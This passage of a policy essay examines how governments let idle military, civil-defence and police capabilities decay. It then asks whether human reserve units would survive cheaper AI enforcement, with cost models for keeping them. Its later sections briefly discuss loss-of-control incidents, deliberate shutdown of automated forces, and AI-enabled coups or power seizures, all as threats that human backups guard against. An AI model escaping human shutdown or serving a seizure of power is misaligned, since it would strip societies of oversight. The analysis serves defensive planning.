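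Tatel's review covers only skills that end in a physical movement, so it excludes command and coordination, such as deciding when to send officers into a crowd. Teams also lose competence faster than their members do. Suppose an arrest team of four succeeds only if all four people can do their part. If 84 percent of officers are competent, about half of the teams will be. If 50 percent are, only one team in sixteen will be. The true drop would be smaller because colleagues cover for each other, but testing officers individually would not reveal it.

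Cannon's testimony gives some idea of how long collective skill takes to build. US military surgeons already knew how to operate when they arrived in Iraq and Afghanistan, but the military needed three to four years to develop a working system for treating the wounded and another five to six to make it excellent. Restoring a lapsed system might be quicker, because some of that time went into creating things that had never existed, but it would still take far longer than an individual's refresher course.

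Surgeons can keep in practice on civilian patients. Police reservists could also practise on real work if their force left them a share of its patrols and arrests, as the Japanese hospital left its doctors half of the rooms. Soldiers have no civilian equivalent of a battle, so they depend on large exercises, the kind of training that the US services reduced in 2013.

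## Comparisons with unused capabilities that kept their funding

Most of the capabilities described so far lost money, people or practice. Those losses don't show that lack of use was the cause, because other unused capabilities may have kept their funding in the same years. Finland and Sweden come closest to a fair comparison. During the Cold War, both stayed outside NATO and prepared for an attack that never came, relying on conscripts, large reserves and emergency stocks. Afterwards, Sweden gave up most of these, while Finland kept most of them.

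### Finland and Sweden after the Cold War

Both countries call their approach *total defence*, which means preparing civilians, companies and public agencies, as well as soldiers, for war. *Rebuilding Sweden's crisis preparedness* (Hägglund, 2020) reports that in the 1950s Sweden had the world's fourth largest air force and extensive stocks of food and oil. After the Cold War, Swedish governments judged an attack unlikely and expected at least ten years' warning if that changed.

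Salonius-Pasternak (2018), in *The Defence of Finland and Sweden*, describes Sweden's defence cuts as the most ruinous self-disarmament in the country's history. Over about two decades, Sweden cut the wartime strength of its army by about 95 percent and that of its navy and air force by 70 percent. Parliament suspended conscription in 2010 by 153 votes to 150. The government had decided in 2004 to phase out the emergency stocks, which officials sold, gave away or destroyed. Officials burned 7.3 million protective masks and cut field hospitals from around fifty to two.

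*Course correction in the Finnish army* (Szymański, 2017) reports that Finland also cut its wartime strength, from 350,000 to 230,000, to save money in 2013 and 2014. In 2017 the government raised the target to 280,000, partly by counting conscripts and border guards it had previously left out.

| | Finland | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly defence spending | about €2.8 billion (2017) | about €4.5 billion (2018) |
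| Share of GDP | 1.3% (2017) | 1% (2016), down from 2.6% in 1990 |
| People available in a war | 280,000 (target) | about 50,000, including 20,000 Home Guard volunteers |
| Conscription | never stopped | suspended from 2010 to 2017 |
| Emergency stocks | kept | mostly gone after 2004 |

Finland could call on more than five times as many people as Sweden for less than two-thirds of the money. The forces were not equivalent, since Sweden was paying for volunteers it could send abroad at short notice. Finland also keeps part of the cost out of its budget. Péria-Peigné (2026) explains in *Finland* that the army has only 4,400 professional soldiers, who train more than 20,000 conscripts a year with help from conscripts further into their service. Each conscript gives up between five and a half months and nearly a year. Much of the equipment is old or second-hand.

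The Finnish reserve also gets little practice. Before 2015 the army called up about 5,000 reservists a year for refresher training, and by 2024 it was training more than 25,000. Even at the higher rate, each member of a 280,000-strong reserve would train about once in eleven years. The law limits an ordinary soldier to 80 days of compulsory refresher training during their entire time in the reserve. Finland tries to limit the loss of skill by keeping companies together after their first service, and a national association runs voluntary courses.

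In Betts's terms, Finland kept its structural readiness and saved on operational readiness. Szymański noted that only one company of Finland's land forces, a special forces unit, could respond at once. He and Péria-Peigné doubt that the country has enough equipment for everyone it might mobilize. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs' *Securing Finland* likewise describes a system that Finland maintained and modernized while letting its readiness fall.

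Neither tight budgets nor willingness to fight explains why Finland and Sweden diverged. Finland's defence budget reached its lowest point in 2016, two years after Russia seized Crimea, by which time most European countries had begun to spend more. In surveys over the ten years to 2017, an average of 74 percent of Finns and 72 percent of Swedes agreed that their country must defend itself if attacked, even if the outcome was uncertain.

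Perceived threat is a better explanation. Finland has a 1,340-kilometre border with Russia, fought the Soviet Union twice between 1939 and 1944, and lost territory. Sweden has no land border with Russia and has not fought a war since 1814. Finnish support for conscription averaged 74 percent and never fell below 63 percent, whereas Swedes split into three nearly equal groups when their parliament suspended it. Officials Péria-Peigné interviewed could not name the decisive factor and tended to say that defence was "in our DNA", which is little help to other countries hoping to follow their example.

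### Finland's levy for emergency stocks

Finland pays for its civilian stocks of fuel, grain and other necessities with a small levy on energy. The money goes into a fund outside the state budget, so the stocks do not compete with schools and hospitals for funding each year. The National Emergency Supply Agency's *Finances* lists the rates before a 2026 reform, including €0.0068 per litre of petrol and €0.00013 per kilowatt-hour of electricity. A driver filling a 50-litre tank paid 34 cents, and a household using 5,000 kilowatt-hours a year paid 65 cents, so few people would have noticed the levy or campaigned against it.

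The levy brought in €42.5 million a year, according to the agency's *Funding and legislation*. The fund's assets, mostly the stocks themselves, are worth about €2 billion, or nearly fifty years of levy revenue at that rate. The agency holds goods that it can sell commercially and stores them within normal supply chains, which should make them easier to replace before they spoil.

Separate funding did not fully protect the stocks. The National Audit Office of Finland's *Funding base for security of supply* (2025) reported that the levy's yearly revenue, adjusted for inflation, had almost halved since the early 2000s and no longer covered the cost of stockpiling. One likely reason is that the rates were fixed amounts per litre or kilowatt-hour, so they did not rise with prices. The supply agency also used the fund to pay for critical work for which some other agencies had set aside no money,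 including the salaries of officials at the national cyber security centre.

According to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *New law supports the strengthening and financial base of security of supply* (2026), Parliament has since raised the levy and shifted it from mostly fossil fuels to mainly electricity, under a law that took effect in April 2026. On its *Funding* page, the agency expects levy revenue of €66 million in 2026 and €92 million in 2027. The same law moved the agency's running costs, about €25 million a year, into the ordinary state budget, where they will have to compete with other spending.

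Finland puts other costs on companies and property owners. Importers and manufacturers must hold three to twelve months' stocks of about 1,400 medicines. Anyone who builds housing or a workplace larger than 1,200 square metres must include a shelter. The country has more than 50,000 shelters, 85 percent of them private. Many serve another purpose in peacetime, but their owners must be able to clear them within 72 hours.

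The Covid pandemic partly tested both countries' stocks. In spring 2020 France and Germany kept medical equipment for their own hospitals, which Sweden had not expected of fellow EU members. Finland opened its emergency stores of masks, but it soon needed more, and the head of the supply agency resigned after a shipment from China proved unfit for hospitals.

### What rebuilding costs Sweden

Sweden had counted on ten years' warning, and it arguably got eight, from the seizure of Crimea in 2014 to the full invasion of Ukraine in 2022. It was slow to use that time. *Sweden* (2024), an analysis by the Polish research centre OSW, notes that military spending stayed at around 1 percent of GDP until 2020. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Central government management of civil defence expansion* (2025) found that the government resumed planning for total defence in 2015 but gave civil defence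 no money of its own until 2018. Some agencies received funds one year and none the next, so they could not plan. Civil preparations did not speed up much until 2022.

Sweden's defence build-up is now expensive. In December 2024 parliament adopted a plan to raise military spending from SEK 122 billion that year to SEK 186 billion in 2030, with another SEK 37.5 billion for civil defence by 2030. Wartime strength is to grow from 88,000 to 130,000 by 2035, twenty years after Sweden changed course. Six months after the plan was adopted, the government raised its target to 3.5 percent of GDP and said it would borrow the money, according to the news site SpaceWar. The Government of Sweden's *New package for stronger civil defence* (2025) added SEK 500 million to SEK 700 million a year for food stocks alone. The state still does not plan to build shelters, because it cannot afford them.

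Even so, Sweden may have saved money overall. Keeping defence spending at 2.6 percent of GDP, instead of letting it fall to 1 percent by 2016, would have required roughly a fifth of one year's GDP in extra spending over those 26 years. The borrowing is expected to add only three percentage points of GDP to the national debt. Sweden was not attacked, so it could spend the savings on other things. But it was less safe in the meantime, since people said at the time that the country could hold out for only a week.

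The cross-party Swedish Defence Commission (2026) concluded in June that Sweden cannot satisfactorily restore its total defence "only once a risk has become a reality", and that it should keep enough capability even through long quiet periods. The Commission found that preparedness stocks and supply agreements were still mostly missing eleven years into the rebuilding.

### Belgian and Dutch mine forces

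FPRI notes that Belgium and the Netherlands kept mine forces that were disproportionately large for their fleets while the US Navy let its own decline. It attributes this to their geography and history. Two world wars left many explosives on the seabed off their coasts that still need clearing, so their crews have real work in peacetime. Both countries have also supplied ships to a NATO mine-clearing group that has operated since 1973.

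The Belgian and Dutch minehunting forces also shrank. The Dutch navy cut its minehunters from ten to six in 2011 to save money. But the two countries later ordered replacements together, six ships for each country, with unmanned equipment. Belgium received the first set of that equipment in early 2026. Belgium manages the purchase of mine ships for both navies and the Netherlands does the same for frigates, so if either country backed out, it would disrupt the other's plans as well as its own.

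Organization probably mattered too. In a navy like Belgium's, which has only two frigates, mine clearance is a large part of the work, and specialists in it can expect to reach senior posts. The US Navy now sends its mine warfare instructors to train in Ostend.

### The US National Guard

The National Guard is a part-time reserve for the US Army and Air Force, but in peacetime each state's governor commands its units. Governors call them out for floods, fires and storms, and more than 50,000 Guard members served after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. The Guard also has bases and part-time jobs in every state, so nearly every member of Congress has constituents who would notice a cut.

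In early 2012 the Air Force proposed cutting 5,100 positions from the Air National Guard and 3,900 from its much larger active force. Governors of both parties objected, and Congress blocked most of the cuts and set up a commission to study the question. GAO found in 1996 that Army planners saw no need for the Army National Guard's eight combat divisions in the two regional wars the Pentagon was then preparing for, but the Guard still has eight division headquarters.

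Local support of this kind protects units but does not ensure that they can fight. Flood relief gives drivers, pilots and medics useful practice, but it does not train tank crews in gunnery or brigades in manoeuvre.

The remaining training can take months, as it did for the 48th Infantry Brigade of the Georgia National Guard. The Army had paired the brigade with an active division and planned to send the two to war together, but when the division left for Saudi Arabia in 1990, an active brigade went in the 48th's place. The Army called up the 48th at the end of November and judged it ready on 28 February 1991, the day the fighting stopped.

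### Minimum numbers set by law

Congress sometimes sets a minimum number of ships or aircraft that the services must keep. Federal law requires the Navy to have at least 11 operational aircraft carriers. In 2019 the Pentagon proposed retiring the carrier *Harry S. Truman* about halfway through its life to avoid the cost of refuelling its reactors. The administration dropped the idea within two months, after members of Congress objected.

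A majority in Congress can relax such a law. When the Navy retired the *Enterprise* in 2012 before its replacement was ready, Congress let the Navy operate with ten carriers until 2017. The law also counts a carrier as operational while it is in a shipyard for scheduled maintenance, so the required number can include ships that are unable to sail. Carriers are a weak test of whether a law can protect a rarely used capability, because the Navy uses them constantly and building them supports thousands of jobs.

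A legal minimum can also force cuts elsewhere. From 2014 the Air Force tried to retire the A-10, an attack aircraft built to destroy tanks, and Congress stopped it for most of a decade. The Air Force complained that the aircraft tied up mechanics it needed for the new F-35. Congress's 1995 spending minimum for ammunition care was better targeted because it protected inspection work rather than the size of the stockpile.

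### Nuclear forces and the Minot incident

US nuclear forces kept their missiles, bombers and crews after the Cold War, although in smaller numbers. Because losing a weapon could be catastrophic and crews stay on alert every day, these forces should have been more likely than any other unused capability to maintain their standards.

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota were moving old cruise missiles to another base for disposal. They loaded six that still had nuclear warheads onto a B-52 bomber, and the crew flew them to Louisiana without knowing the warheads were aboard. Several people had failed to make required checks, and for about 36 hours nobody realized the warheads were missing.

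James Schlesinger, who as defence secretary had approved the Army's sixteen divisions in 1974, led one of the inquiries that followed. His task force found that focus, expertise, readiness, resources and discipline in the Air Force's nuclear work had seriously eroded since the Cold War. A shortage of money was therefore part of the problem, even though the weapons had survived. The Air Force had also disbanded Strategic Air Command in 1992 and divided its bombers and missiles between commands that had other priorities. The Navy reorganised its mine specialists in a similar way in 2006.

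In 2009 the Air Force put its bombers and long-range missiles under a new command, but problems continued. In 2014 the Air Force found that more than 90 missile officers at a base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or known about the cheating. A Pentagon review that year found that three missile bases had been sharing one set of tools for attaching warheads and sending it to each other by courier, even though the nuclear force cost billions of dollars a year.

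### Cheaper ways to keep a force

A government that will not pay for a full-time force can keep a cheaper one. In May 1990, as the Cold War was ending, Reischauer (1990), head of the Congressional Budget Office, gave a Senate committee estimates for several such forces.

| Type of unit | Yearly operating cost of a reserve unit, as a share of an active one |
|---|---|
| Army heavy division | 20% |
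| Marine division | 25% |
| Navy air wing | 55% |
| Air Force F-16 wing | 70% |
| Ten frigates | 80% |

The savings are largest where people make up most of the cost, because reservists are paid for only about 36 days of drill a year plus call-ups. A ship or aircraft needs full-time upkeep whoever operates it. The figures for the Army and the F-16s probably exaggerate the savings, since they compare active units in Europe with reserve units in the United States. Reserve ground units would need perhaps several months to mobilize, compared with days or weeks for active ones. Many reserve air units could be ready about as soon as active units based at home. Recruiting also limits the size of a drilling reserve, because its members must live within driving distance of where they drill.

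Reischauer also examined ways to keep capacity with even fewer people. A *cadre* division would keep about 3,000 experienced officers and sergeants, and in a war the Army would fill it with soldiers who had left within the previous 18 months. The Air Force could store aircraft, check them every 90 days and overhaul them once a year, while nearby reserve squadrons kept extra staff who knew how to operate them. The Navy could moor four or five similar ships together, with a full crew on one to look after the rest. In a war, that crew would split up to form the core of each ship's crew.

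He compared two packages, each added to an active force that had already shrunk by about a fifth.

| | More drilling reserves | Mostly cadre and stored forces |
|---|---|---|
| Army divisions added | 2 | 5 |
| Fighter wings added | 5 | 7 |
| Ships added | 35 | 68 |
| Extra yearly cost, 1990 dollars | $10.6 billion | $8.3 billion |
| Extra Army ground capability after full mobilization | 9% | 22% |
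| Extra Air Force tactical capability after full mobilization | 23% | 32% |

The capability figures that make the cadre and stored forces look inexpensive assume that everyone has mobilized, and they don't measure how well the forces would fight. Stored ships and aircraft might need several months longer to mobilize than drilling reserves. The plan also required 163,000 more former service members whom the government could recall, and a smaller active force produces fewer of them each year. Officers warned that a posting to a division without troops would hurt morale and attract weaker candidates. Reischauer suspected that some of them disliked any plan that made active forces look replaceable, but he admitted that there was little experience to judge by. He suggested that Congress order the Army to create one or two cadre divisions and see how they performed.

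A loss of quality matters more in units that must fight first. In *Is Readiness Overrated?*, a Cato Institute paper, George (1999) argued that only the forces needed for a crisis or the opening of a war had to be ready, and that the rest could go into the reserves or storage. The main obstacle to his argument was the memory of Task Force Smith, the 540 poorly equipped Americans whom North Korean tanks and infantry routed in July 1950. George ranked poor readiness only about fifth among seven major causes of the defeat. The North Koreans had a much larger army and 150 tanks, American commanders had underestimated them, and the task force was alone in a bad position, so even an elite unit would probably have had to retreat.

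He based his argument on the Pentagon's forecast that no major threat would appear before 2015. The forecast was good, since Russia seized Crimea in 2014, but Sweden's experience suggests that governments may not start rebuilding when they are warned.

### Protections that recur

The capabilities that survived had several kinds of protection, and nearly all of them deteriorated in some way despite it.

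| Capability | What helped protect it | What slipped |
|---|---|---|
| Finland's reserve | Nearby threat, conscription law, public support | Refresher training, speed of response |
| Finland's civilian stocks | Nearby threat, separate levy | Real value of the levy |
| Belgian and Dutch mine forces | Wartime explosives to clear, commitments to allies | Number of Dutch ships |
| US National Guard | Governors, local jobs, disaster work | Readiness for large-scale combat |
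| US aircraft carriers | Legal minimum, constant use, shipyard jobs | Briefly, the minimum itself |
| US nuclear forces | Foreign nuclear threat, daily alert | Discipline, expertise, some equipment |

Most of these protections apply to things that outsiders can count, such as units, ships and tonnes of grain, and few apply to practice or standards. For example, a governor will fight to keep a Guard base open but has less reason to ask how well its brigade can shoot.

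None of these protections is enough on its own. Iran had mined the Gulf in the 1980s, but the US Navy still let its minesweeping force decline. Sweden's conscription law was more than a century old, but parliament suspended conscription by a majority of three votes. A powerful senator supported Loran-C until he lost his seat.

It is also hard to tell which protection preserved the funding, because few of these cases differ in only one respect. Finland faces a closer threat than Sweden, and has a different history and a different way of paying for stocks. The National Guard benefits from governors' support, the jobs it provides and its role in disaster response. These cases are well known partly because the capabilities survived, and a fair count would include protected programmes that governments cut anyway.

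A comparison within Finland at least holds the threat and the public constant. The ordinary defence budget pays for reservists' training, while the levy pays for civilian stocks. Training had fallen to 5,000 reservists a year by the time Russia seized Crimea, and it more than tripled within about three years. The levy gradually lost value over two decades, and parliament did not raise it until 2026. The comparison is not exact, because exercises are easier to expand than stockpiles. But it suggests that separate funding can protect a reserve from sudden cuts but also keep it out of the yearly budget debate, where someone might notice that it needs more money.

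## Whether human units would survive cheaper AI enforcement

No government has yet had to decide whether to keep people in reserve behind a fully automated army or police force, because nobody has built one. Any claim about what would happen to human fallback units is therefore a forecast, based on how governments have treated other idle capacity and on arguments about how cheap AI would change their incentives.

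### How far automation had gone by the end of 2026

Automation has gone furthest in attack drones. Armies in Ukraine and the Middle East use them in large numbers, though people still pilot or supervise many of them. Arresting people, guarding prisoners and controlling crowds are much less automated.

The United States has the most ambitious public plan. On 30 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread robotic weapons through all the services (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A Senate committee had proposed a robot-warfare command under a four-star general in June (Novelly 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). The command does not exist yet, but in a memo of 30 November the project's leaders said they aim for it to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent 2026, *Internal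 Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Such a command needs a law, but they wrote that Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass one.

Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, gives the best public cost figures. The Pentagon asked for $53.6 billion for drones in its 2027 budget:

| Purpose | Request for 2027 |
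|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | $16.9 billion |
| Defending against drones | $14.4 billion |
| Contested logistics (supplying forces under attack) | $13.5 billion |
| Collaborative autonomy (machines that work together) | $4.5 billion |
| Institutional systems and personnel | $4.3 billion |

Hegseth also wants a one-time investment of about $50 billion and expects the Pentagon to have millions of one-way attack drones within years. Congress may not provide that money, since the command's start-up funds depend on a special budget bill that may not pass, according to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports more spending on drones but warns that one-time funding will not be enough.

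So far the Pentagon is mainly trying to replace expensive weapons, and people only indirectly. The Express Tribune's *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a shift away from costly conventional weapons. The new command's stated mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more on each engagement than the United States does. That goal threatens crewed aircraft and ships more than infantry. The Pentagon is also creating new military jobs working with robots.

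These figures are the prices governments pay for machines, which can differ greatly from the cost of using them to do a person's job. In 2023 New York's police leased a wheeled patrol robot for the Times Square subway station at about $9 an hour, well below the city's minimum wage. An officer had to accompany it, so the patrol cost more than an officer alone, and the police withdrew the robot within months. Robots have improved since then, but the cost of using a newer one still depends on how many people it needs.

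### The case that human units would disappear

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues expect competition and cost to push states towards automation. A country that relies on people for its defence may fall behind a rival that gives more of the work to AI. AI may also be expensive to introduce but cheaper than people in the long run. Kulveit and colleagues make the cost argument about civil servants, but it should apply at least as well to guards and patrol officers, because pay is most of what a guard costs.

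Fujimoto and Benz (2026), researchers at an American national laboratory, apply this reasoning to armed forces in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They predict that military leaders will "inevitably" conclude that AI should replace human operators because it is faster and potentially cheaper. An officer who turned down the better system could look irresponsible.

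Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) explain in *Superintelligence Strategy* how people could lose control of a military without anyone planning it. Officials make a series of small decisions that each seem sensible because they save time or money. These decisions become harder to reverse, because a modern force that gave up its AI would be outmatched. Hendrycks and his co-authors advise states to adopt AI-enabled weapons, so they expect this pressure to move even governments that understand the danger.

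Weak states might automate for a different reason. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) suggests that a long war can wear down a fragile state's institutions until it uses AI in place of the officials and officers it lacks. Such a state would have few experienced people to form a reserve, because they would have left before AI filled the gap. The paper treats this as plausible but dependent on circumstances. The effect could be much smaller, or reverse, if AI helps people do their jobs instead of replacing them.

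These authors explain why people might lose the daily work, but they do not ask whether a state would then keep some of those people in reserve. For that, we have to look to past cases. When the US government closed Loran-C, it cited the system's small number of users, and a human reserve would be open to the same objection as soon as machines took over the daily work.

Cheaper AI enforcement would not inevitably eliminate human units, because the military can be slow to automate. The Senate Appropriations Committee complained that the Pentagon was slow to buy innovative technology and to apply the lessons of recent wars. Pilots and ship captains have built careers around crewed aircraft and ships, and they can delay automation for years. But they have much less reason to defend a reserve of riflemen or prison guards.

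The current budget doesn't test this forecast either, because it is growing. The committee called its 2027 recommendation the largest in American history, adjusted for inflation, so Congress can buy drones without disbanding brigades. The hard choice between them would come later, if a government had to save money when machines already did most of the work.

### The case that human units would last

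Police forces and prisons employ people in almost every district, and politicians notice when those jobs are at risk, as they did with the Air National Guard in 2012. Many police and prison officers also have unions that bargain over staffing and campaign in elections. A 1978 law bars American soldiers from forming unions, although soldiers in several European countries have them.

Unions often protect their current members better than they protect the job. Airliners used to carry a flight engineer as well as two pilots, and pilots' unions fought to keep a third person in the cockpit of new aircraft. In 1981 a presidential panel judged that two pilots were enough. Flight engineers kept working in older aircraft, and the job gradually disappeared as airlines retired those aircraft. A police union might accept a similar bargain, in which nobody loses a job but the force stops hiring. The last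 officers who had made arrests would then retire within about 30 years.

Public distrust can stop a government from arming machines, at least for a time. In November 2022 San Francisco's legislators voted to let the police use robots to kill people in extreme circumstances, but reversed the decision a week later after protests. Distrust can also fade. New York's police gave up a robot dog in 2021 after public complaints, and two years later the city announced it was buying two. People who dislike armed robots may also be satisfied if a human supervises each one, and that would not require a separate human unit able to work without robots.

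Many legal duties to involve humans could be met without keeping enough people to replace the machines. A Pentagon directive first issued in 2012 called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which one person at a screen might provide without being able to take over the machine's work. Prisons have a stronger legal reason to keep human staff. The US Supreme Court held in 1989 that the constitution does not generally oblige a state to protect people from private violence, but that a state has some responsibility for the safety of people it holds in custody. A prison with no staff to send when its automated guards failed would therefore be more likely to lose a lawsuit than a city whose patrol robots had stopped.

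Disaster work could give a reserve something useful to do every year, as it does for the National Guard. Floods and fires would test the unit's vehicles, radios and chain of command, and the public would see the results. But its members would get little practice at arrests or crowd control, and robots may eventually take over some of the rescue work too.

The remaining reason to keep human units is fear of a common-mode failure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues for building independent backups and replacement capacity before a crisis, because an unexpected combination of failures could defeat several protections at once. A government might also need to turn off its own machines. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) considers incidents in which people lose control of an AI system and must restrict or shut down critical infrastructure to contain it. The shutdown could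 itself do serious harm, so a society needs to be able to survive it.

A government with trained people ready to take over could shut down its automated police at the first sign of trouble. Without them, it would be tempted to wait for proof. The reserve might therefore prevent some disasters by making an early shutdown practical. Loran-C had no such value as a backup to GPS, because nobody expected the government to switch off GPS on purpose.

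Officials would have to take this danger seriously through many years in which nothing went wrong, as American officials have done with nuclear war but not with sea mines. A frightening partial failure of an automated force would probably help the reserve's budget more than any of these arguments, at least until people forgot it.

### How one cut justifies the next

In an invented example, a country keeps a human reserve that costs $200 million a year. Its automated force has a 1 percent chance of failing in any year, and a failure would cost $30 billion, so the average loss is $300 million a year. A well-trained reserve would avert 80 percent of this loss, which makes it worth $240 million a year, $40 million more than it costs. If the reserve averted less than two-thirds of the loss, it would cost more than it was worth.

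If poor training halves the reserve's effectiveness, the reserve averts only 40 percent of the loss and is worth $120 million. It still costs $200 million, so cutting it looks rational.

The break-even chance is the yearly chance of failure at which the reserve is worth exactly what it costs. A well-trained reserve saves $24 billion in a failure, so its break-even chance is its $200 million cost divided by $24 billion, or 0.83 percent. A poorly trained reserve saves $12 billion, which doubles the break-even chance to 1.67 percent. At the assumed 1 percent chance of failure, the reserve is worth keeping only if it is well trained.

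Now suppose that training accounts for $40 million of the reserve's cost, and officials cut all of it.

| State of the reserve | Yearly cost | Loss averted | Yearly value | Value minus cost | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | $200 million | 80% | $240 million | +$40 million | 0.83% |
| Poorly trained at the old cost | $200 million | 40% | $120 million | −$80 million | 1.67% |
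| Poorly trained after the cut | $160 million | 40% | $120 million | −$40 million | 1.33% |
| Abolished | $0 | 0% | $0 | $0 | – |

Skills take time to fade, so at first the reserve seems to do the same job for less money. Some years later, an auditor finds that it costs $160 million but is worth only $120 million, and recommends abolishing it. The auditor's arithmetic is correct, and abolishing the unit is better than keeping it poorly trained.

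But the auditor has left out an even better option, which is to restore the training that cost $40 million a year and provided $120 million of protection. This option can disappear if the officials wait, because the instructors may leave and the unit may then need new ones as well as better equipment. If restoring the unit's old quality adds more than $80 million a year to the $160 million it already costs, the restored unit is no longer worth keeping either. Every decision after the original cut could then be reasonable, even though the cut itself was a mistake.

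The reserve has little margin even before the cut. It has to avert at least two-thirds of the loss to be worth $200 million, so a drop from 80 percent to 65 percent would put it below that threshold. A small change in the forecast has the same effect. If officials lower their estimate of the chance of failure from 1 percent to 0.8 percent after a few quiet years, a well-trained reserve is worth $192 million, and they can justify abolishing it. They might be right. If the true chance is 0.5 percent, even the best-trained reserve is worth only $120 million, and the country should spend the money on something else.

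The human reserve would be worth more if the government might also have to shut the machines down deliberately. If the chance of that were 0.5 percent each year, and a shutdown did as much damage as a failure, a well-trained reserve would be worth $360 million. A poorly trained one would be worth $180 million, which is more than its reduced cost of $160 million.

A second set of machines could remove much of the need for people. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. They worry that a small group could use AI to seize power, but the policy could also protect against a shared fault. If a second supplier's system averted 70 percent of the loss in the example, an average loss of $90 million a year would remain. A human reserve that averted 80 percent of that would be worth only $72 million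 a year.

The value of a second AI supplier as a backup depends on how independent it is of the first. The two might use the same chips, data centres or satellite links, and an intruder able to disable one system might disable both. Human units would be a more independent backup. Even so, a ministry would find a second contract easier to arrange than decades of recruiting and training, and a company would be lobbying for the contract.

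### Where the historical analogy is weak

A sextant works when every computer on a ship has failed, but human units might depend on the same equipment as the machines, and in the military on the same supply system, and fail with them. If the Pentagon's spending on contested logistics leads to robots delivering food and ammunition, one fault could stop the robots that fight and also cut off supplies to the soldiers meant to replace them. A human reserve may therefore cost more than historical examples suggest, because the state would also have to maintain separate communications, transport and stores.

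*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes military AI as a wide range of systems, including software that recommends targets, swarms of weapons and programs for logistics and paperwork. A weakness in one often does not apply to another, so partial failures of an automated force may be more common than total ones. The remaining machines could then cover some of the gap, which weakens the case for a large human reserve.

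But different machines can still depend on the same information. Wood and colleagues discuss MetaConstellation, a Palantir platform that combines data from satellites, radars and other sensors. If several kinds of weapon relied on a single platform for battlefield data, a fault in it could give all of them wrong information. The size of the reserve should depend on how many of these shared dependencies exist, so a government would have to map them.

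Older reserves could also draw on a large active force for recruits and instructors. The cadre divisions that the Congressional Budget Office considered in 1990 relied on soldiers who had recently left the Army. Automation would shrink that supply. A hypothetical police reserve of 10,000 members who each serve ten years needs 1,000 new members a year. If the regular force has 100,000 officers who each stay for 20 years, 5,000 leave each year, and the reserve has to attract one in five of them. If machines reduce the regular force to 10,000, only 500 leave each year, and the reserve would fall short even if all of them joined.

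The military could train beginners instead, but experienced people have to teach them, and skills fade without practice. Ambitious people may also prefer to work with robots. Hegseth wants career paths for what he calls a new generation of "autonomous warfighters", and the leaders of his project planned to instruct the services on robotics jobs by 4 December 2026. The officers who choose those careers would later decide how much to spend on units that work without robots.

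Nobody knows how often an automated force would fail, and officials would learn this very slowly from experience. Ten years without a failure are about 95 percent likely if the annual chance of failure is half a percent, 90 percent likely if it is 1 percent, and 82 percent likely if it is 2 percent, so a quiet decade would do very little to help officials tell which rate is right. They would need about 360 years without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the annual chance was below the break-even figure of 0.83 percent. The software would change many times during that period, so the early years might provide no evidence about later versions. Tests and near misses would provide better information if officials reported them honestly.

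Enemies and criminals would improve as well, so human units could become less useful even if they were maintained. Loran-C, a navigation signal, would have been about as useful in 2026 as in 2006, but however well an infantry brigade trains to fight other brigades, it may have little chance against a large force of drones. Police would have this problem too. Kempkey and colleagues report that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from five in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023. The problem would be smaller for police than for soldiers, though, because many arrests and prison disturbances would involve unarmed people, whom trained officers can deal with.

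People also make worse decisions in the emergencies a government would keep them for. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), on AI in critical infrastructure, notes that AI can fail when events go beyond its modelled assumptions, while stress and too much information impair human judgement. The 80 percent in the example could therefore be optimistic even for a well-trained unit. A reserve called out during a citywide failure would have to work out what had gone wrong while doing a job its members rarely did.

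Unlike the older backups, people can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this restrains governments, because soldiers and police may refuse to harm the population they come from, or may let a government fall. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer warning of American missiles to be a false alarm and did not follow the procedure for reporting an attack. This independence gives citizens who value it a reason to keep human units even if the machines never fail, but it also gives a ruler who fears a mutiny a reason to abolish them even if that saves no money. Davidson and colleagues warn that leaders could replace their personnel with AI systems loyal only to the leaders. A small reserve would be a weak restraint on such a ruler if machines controlled most of the weapons. It would also be slightly less reliable as a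 backup, since some members might not turn out for a task they thought was wrong.

### Which protections would transfer

If governments treat human units as they have treated other reserves, the units would probably lose their skills before their buildings and titles. Police and prison units would last longer than combat units, because local jobs, unions and some legal duties would help protect them, and because people would remain useful against most of the threats these units face. Armies would be under greater pressure from rivals. Governments are more likely to reduce hiring and cancel exercises over several years than to abolish all human units suddenly.

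The most promising protection is to leave human officers a permanent share of the real work, perhaps a tenth of patrols and arrests. This would keep them in practice, maintain a supply of instructors, give residents a reason to care about the unit and lower the reserve's net cost. If the officers in the invented example did $60 million of useful police work a year, only the other $140 million would count as the cost of the reserve, and its break-even chance would fall from 0.83 percent to 0.58 percent. This would do much less for soldiers.

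Reserving a tenth of the work for officers has a drawback, because every budget review would show that machines could do it for less. Officers would also have to do this work without AI. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) suggests tracking how well people perform unaided after months of using AI. If their output with AI rises while their unaided performance falls, they are becoming less able to serve as a fallback, which an ordinary productivity report would not show.

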